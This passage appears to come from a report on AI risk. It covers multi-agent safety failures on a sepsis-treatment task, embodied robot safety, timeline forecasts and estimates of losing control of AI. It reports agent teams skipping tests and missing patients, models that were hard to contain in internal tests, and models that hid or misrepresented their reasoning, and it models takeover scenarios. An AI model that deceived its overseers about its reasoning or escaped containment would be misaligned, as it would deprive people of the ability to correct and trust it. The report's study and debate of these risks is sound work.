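In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Treating only 27 of the sepsis patients, the fewest that would meet the 95% target,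 would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with two less capable models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone.

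Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap, but less in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

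The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when missed cases are fatal, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. The tests also covered only Claude models. Still, the results show a difficulty for developers, who want agents to stay within their assigned tasks but also to report problems outside them.

### Doubts inside the companies

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' best internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to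 stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold models back even if this put it at a disadvantage.

The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot test the models they describe. But their account fits what OpenAI has published about Astra's written reasoning. The July attack also supports Anthropic's reply, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

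### A robot's controller changes what a model can do

A general model that cannot keep a humanoid robot upright can still choose where the robot goes if a ready-made policy controls its walking. Berman and colleagues argue that testing a model alone therefore understates what it could do in the physical world, because a company using robots would normally supply such a policy.

Safety testers would need to repeat their tests with each important combination of model, robot and controller, because a customer could make a model much more dangerous by connecting it to better equipment. Berman and colleagues also want ways to limit a model's physical access, so that it can move some objects but not others. For example, separate software might allow a kitchen robot to handle plates but prevent it from handling knives.

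Security is part of the control problem because anyone who takes over a robot's controller can use the robot's abilities. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a security flaw that let a nearby attacker take over several Unitree robot models and spread the attack from one robot to another.

### What changes when an agent has a body

A robot can crush someone's hand before a person or a monitoring program has time to react, and that injury can't be undone the way deleted files can often be restored from a backup. But a robot is in one place, and people can see it. Someone noticed the robot dog charging at the glass door, while nobody could have read 500 agent messages an hour.

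Robots are much safer when they move slowly, partly because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. A 60-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has 30 joules of kinetic energy, but at a quarter of that speed it has less than 2. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to press a stop button, the faster robot travels 1.5 metres before the command arrives and the slower one less than 40 centimetres. Force limits also reduce the harm a robot can do before someone intervenes. But neither measure solves the problem of stopping a humanoid without making it fall.

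Robots also need to recognise dangers unrelated to speed or force, such as mixing the wrong cleaning products. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests models on such situations, some based on hospital injury reports. In the first results, the best method agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. A machine that misjudged roughly one in six such situations would not be safe in a home, though answering questions is different from controlling a robot.

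### Standards and laws for robots

Most robot safety rules cover a machine and its intended use, regardless of the software that controls it. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Neither was designed mainly for humanoids that must keep their balance, and a separate standard for such robots was still in preparation in 2025.

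The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning that can change its own behaviour. That requirement might not cover a robot in which a general model chooses the tasks while conventional software handles emergency stops. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses loss of control, but it applies to the companies that develop the models, and they may not know which robots their customers will connect to them.

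In a 2025 paper, Jared Perlo and colleagues argued that rules written for industrial robots and driverless cars do not cover all the risks of embodied AI. They recommended mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. Requiring new tests every time a robot gets a new general model might lead owners to put off updates that fix dangerous faults, but without that requirement, a robot could stay certified while running a model that nobody had tested on it.

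## What forecasters expect, and how likely they think loss of control is

The sooner much more capable systems arrive, the more urgently governments need rules for AI and robots. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for AI that matches or beats the best human researchers to 2027 or 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large panel had expected AI to master office work around 2050. Estimates of the danger vary just as widely, partly because people often have different outcomes in mind when they give a number.

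### When AI might match the best researchers

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, though their medians were later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

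They reached these dates in several ways. Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's most detailed model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which AI now speeds up progress as much as they think it does. The estimates agree partly because the methods share evidence, much of it from one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

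The AI Futures Project has changed its dates quickly before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep rather than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A date that can move that much so quickly is probably not accurate to within a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts, and Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

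Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance by 2040 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

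Ege Erdil, who expects AI to transform the economy through ordinary jobs, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The title of Erdil's 2025 interview on Metacast put AGI 30 years away, so if the two milestones are similar, Erdil's date is now about 15 years earlier.

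### The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

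Lifland and colleagues therefore calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (close to 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.2, and with the higher figure it gives 2.4. Dates that depend on this number should therefore have a correspondingly wide range.

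Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic withheld much of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a securities filing that month, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

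In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

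Both could be right if the effect appeared within a few weeks, or if AI helped the company release models sooner without making each one much better. Anthropic may also be ahead of other companies. Until a second company's data show a similar acceleration, the 2027 dates depend heavily on one company's experience.

Even if AI research goes twice as fast, the wait for useful robots may not halve. METR measured progress on well-specified computer tasks, while roboticists also need physical trials, durable parts and factories. Suppose a good household robot is ten years away at the old pace, with five years for ideas and software and five for trials and production. Doubling the speed of the software work would cut the wait to seven and a half years, and finishing it instantly would still leave five. The wait would shrink further if AI designed simulators good enough to replace most of the trials,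 as Michael hopes.

### Robots and wider automation

Many of the best-known forecasts leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts about AGI, collected between April 20 and May 11. The institute defined AGI as AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

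In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked a broader question in a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when AI could fully automate labour. DailyAI reports the median answers.

| Who forecast it | What has to happen | Median date | Includes physical work |
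|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined for the panel | 2050 | No |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Yes |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Yes |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the panel's median date is 2050, with a 50% chance of a date between 2039 and 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, which is 62.5% of the way through that distribution (0.5/0.8). Most of the advances that persuaded Patel and Lifland came after the panel had answered.

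Subtracting one of these dates from another can't show how far robots will lag behind office agents. In 2023, researchers expected machines to do every task, including plumbing, by 2047, three years before the 2026 panel's date for non-physical work alone. The 69-year difference between the two answers from 2023 is also hard to take literally, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this difference to the question's wording.

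People who discuss the lag disagree widely about its length. Bayesian Investor expects capable robots around 2030, which would leave almost no lag, while Lee thinks that just making such robots cheap and common would take 10 to 20 years.

In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts, gave a 74% chance that somebody will sell a general-purpose robot before 2030 that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). That would be a real achievement, but the robot could meet this description and still make frequent mistakes. 1X already takes orders for a home robot at $20,000, so the price condition is easier to meet than the learning condition.

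### How past forecasts have fared

Early AI researchers were much too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that within 20 years machines would do any work a person can do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

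AI has improved at mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

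Optimists did worse in a different selection of forecasts. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, but three of the four failures were about AI doing jobs. Todd mostly checked forecasts of test scores and revenue, and adds that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

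In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts mostly came true, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. A good record of predicting AI's abilities is therefore weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict when robots will fill factories or whether governments will respond to a dangerous model.

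Forecasters have also been wrong about investment in robots. In State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, analysts admit they expected investment to trail off because companies would struggle to find paying uses. Companies did struggle, but funding roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025 because investors bet that general AI models would solve the problem.

### How likely people think a catastrophe is

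Nobody has a track record at predicting whether people will permanently lose control of AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million settled forecasting questions, which found that group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some very high-stakes areas. The study's longest forecasts looked only years ahead, not the decades that most estimates of AI risk cover.

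The four main sets of estimates also cover different outcomes. AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed in 2023 about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and asked separately about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. It later put similar questions to its expert panel, and its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) put similar questions to four AI models. In the table, "catastrophe" means an event caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

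| Who estimated it | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.3%, 2% and 5% |
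| Four AI models, September 2026 | Catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% |

Only the second row is specifically about losing control. A terrorist who used AI to design a disease could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of the AI. People could also lose control gradually, with few deaths. But the second row's median cannot be taken at face value, because it is twice the first row's even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to the first row's outcome. The wording, or the particular researchers who answered, must have made a large difference.

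Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it expected, its estimate for 2030 rose by about 42%. An AI model matched superforecasters on a standard forecasting test in July 2026, but that test uses questions whose answers soon become known.

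Some people inside the AI companies give much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. But in the 2025 Axios interview it cites, Amodei spoke of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

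Others have warned of the risk without estimating its probability. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). These people know more than outsiders about unreleased models. But worried researchers are more likely to speak publicly, so we can't infer from their statements what a typical colleague thinks.

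Broader surveys suggest that the worry is common. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, 63% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would advance beyond human control, SmarterArticles reports. In a later survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier models, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). However, a researcher could support a slowdown while thinking the chance of disaster was only 2%.

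### Why superforecasters and AI specialists have differed

In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists considered a catastrophe nearly six times as likely as superforecasters did. The ratio was larger for extinction, which specialists put at about 3% and superforecasters at 0.4%.

The two groups' forecasts may differ because they started with different evidence. Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened, and humanity has survived every danger so far. Specialists are more likely to begin with how AI systems work and ask what could go wrong. Both kinds of evidence are weak, because AI is a technology that has never existed before and many plausible stories about how things could go wrong never come true. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to become specialists in its risks.

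In 2022, superforecasters also expected slower progress than the experts did, which makes a disaster by any given date less likely. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, and their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. If expected speed was the main reason the two groups disagreed about the risk, superforecasters should now give a catastrophe a much higher probability than they did in 2022. If they don't, the disagreement is probably about whether capable AI would be dangerous at all.

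### How much robots change the estimate

An invented example can show when the disagreement about robots matters. Let P be the chance that people lose control of AI by 2040:

P = C × G × M

C is the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by then. G is the chance that such an AI has or gains enough power to keep control, and M is the chance that an AI with that much power is misaligned and people fail to correct it. Suppose C is 60% and M is 10%.

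On one view, an AI can keep control only if robots can run its power stations and chip factories. Suppose the AI would have a 50% chance of gaining control of such robots if they existed. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they will exist by 2040 would then set G at 5%, while someone who thinks the chance is 80% would set it at 40%.

On another view, an AI could also keep control through computer networks, money and people. If its chance of gaining enough power is 40% without capable robots and 50% with them, the robot sceptic would now set G at 41% and the optimist at 48%.

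| What the AI needs to keep control | Robots unlikely by 2040 (10%) | Robots likely by 2040 (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that can replace human workers | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Networks, money and people, with or without robots | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Disagreement about robots changes the estimated risk eightfold if an AI needs them, but by only about a sixth if it doesn't. The top row is the better guide to the risk of extinction, while the bottom row may be more accurate for loss of control in general.

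Raising M from 10% to 50% would multiply every result in both rows by five, so two people who agree about robots can still disagree greatly about the danger. The three factors also affect one another. For example, if robots arrive late, people may have more time to find and correct a misaligned system, which would reduce M even for an AI that doesn't need robots.
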